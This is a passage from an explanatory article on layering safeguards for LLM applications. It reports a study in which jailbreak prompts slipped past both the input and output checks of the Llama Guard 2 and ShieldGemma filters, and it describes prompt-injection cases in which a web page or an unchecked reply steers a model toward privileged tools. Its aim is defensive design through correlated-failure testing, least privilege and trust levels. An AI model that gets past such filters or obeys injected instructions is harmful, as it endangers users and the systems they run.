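| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |

In the middle column, the second check is worth having but the third adds very little. A developer who assumed the checks failed independently would expect one harmful output in 1,000 to get past all three, but one in 20 did.

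Separate checks can fail in the same way if their errors have a common cause. Two classifiers may have learned from the same examples or follow a policy with the same gap. Two filters may use the same faulty parser. A second model may treat the same invented software package as real that the first one did.

Ball and colleagues tested using one filter to check both the prompt and the reply. They used 1,097 prompts designed to get around safety measures and three models modified to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts, then 59% to 67% of the replies to those prompts, depending on the model. As a result, 20% to 23% of the original prompts got through both checks. With ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, 66% to 71% did.

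If Llama Guard had missed replies at the same rate as prompts, and independently, only 12% would have got through. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the second stage often failed where the first had. The study does not report how the filter would have judged replies to the prompts it blocked, and some of the replies it passed may have been harmless. Both filters are old, so current ones may do better.

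A developer can measure how often two checks fail together by running both on the same labelled outputs and counting the cases that both miss. Multiplying their published miss rates does not measure this. The test set should include attacks, because an attacker will look for outputs that get past every layer.

Checks that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. For example, a misleading sentence in a refund message can cause a classifier to score the message incorrectly, but it has no effect on a rule that looks up the order.

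### Limiting what the destination may do

In its entry on generative AI output, MITRE warns that developers may overestimate how well input filtering and model alignment work. Because developers cannot trust a model's output, MITRE advises them to run the model "in an untrusted or non-privileged space." This limits the damage when checking and cleaning both fail.

Take the earlier example of a user who asks a chat feature to delete every database table. Suppose the model writes the query and every check passes it. The result then depends on the permissions of the database account that the program uses:

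```
query                                  DROP TABLE orders

account that may do anything           the database deletes the table
account that may only read orders      the database refuses
```

The database parses the command itself and then checks whether the account may perform the action. It does not have to recognise an attack or judge what the user meant, so an unusual spelling or a coded prompt makes no difference. The check is exact, so it does not share a classifier's errors, although an administrator can still set the permissions wrongly.

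OWASP warns that the damage can be greater when an application gives the model more privileges than its users should have. In one of its scenarios, a general-purpose model sends its replies to an extension that also has administrative functions meant for a more privileged model. An unchecked reply makes the extension shut down for maintenance. Giving the two models separate accounts would prevent this if only the privileged model's account could shut the extension down.

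Glukhov and colleagues describe a more general system in their 2023 paper. It gives every user, model, tool and file a level of trust, and applies rules such as these:

- A tool carries out instructions only from a user or model with at least its own level of trust.
- A model may read only from sources with at least its own level of trust.
- A model may change only files at its own level or below.

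Suppose a web page has a low trust level and a payment tool has a high one. A model allowed to read the page must also have a low level, so the payment tool will ignore the model's output, whatever instructions the page contains.

Strictly applying these rules would prevent a lot of useful work, such as paying an invoice that arrived by e-mail. Checks can allow controlled exceptions. For example, the low-trust model could fill in an approved template with an invoice number and an amount, and the payment system would pay only if both matched the company's own records.

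Permissions have to be narrow to be useful. An account that can only read the orders table cannot delete it, but a query through that account could still reveal every customer's address. The shop can reduce this risk by limiting the account to the logged-in customer's orders. If the program needs to delete records, the shop can keep backups and require a person's approval.

A program can cause harm using only the permissions it needs. A refund system allowed to pay up to €100 can still send €45 to the wrong customer. Permissions also cannot control what people do with the text they read, so a service that answers questions about medicines or weapons still depends on checks that can only estimate the risk.
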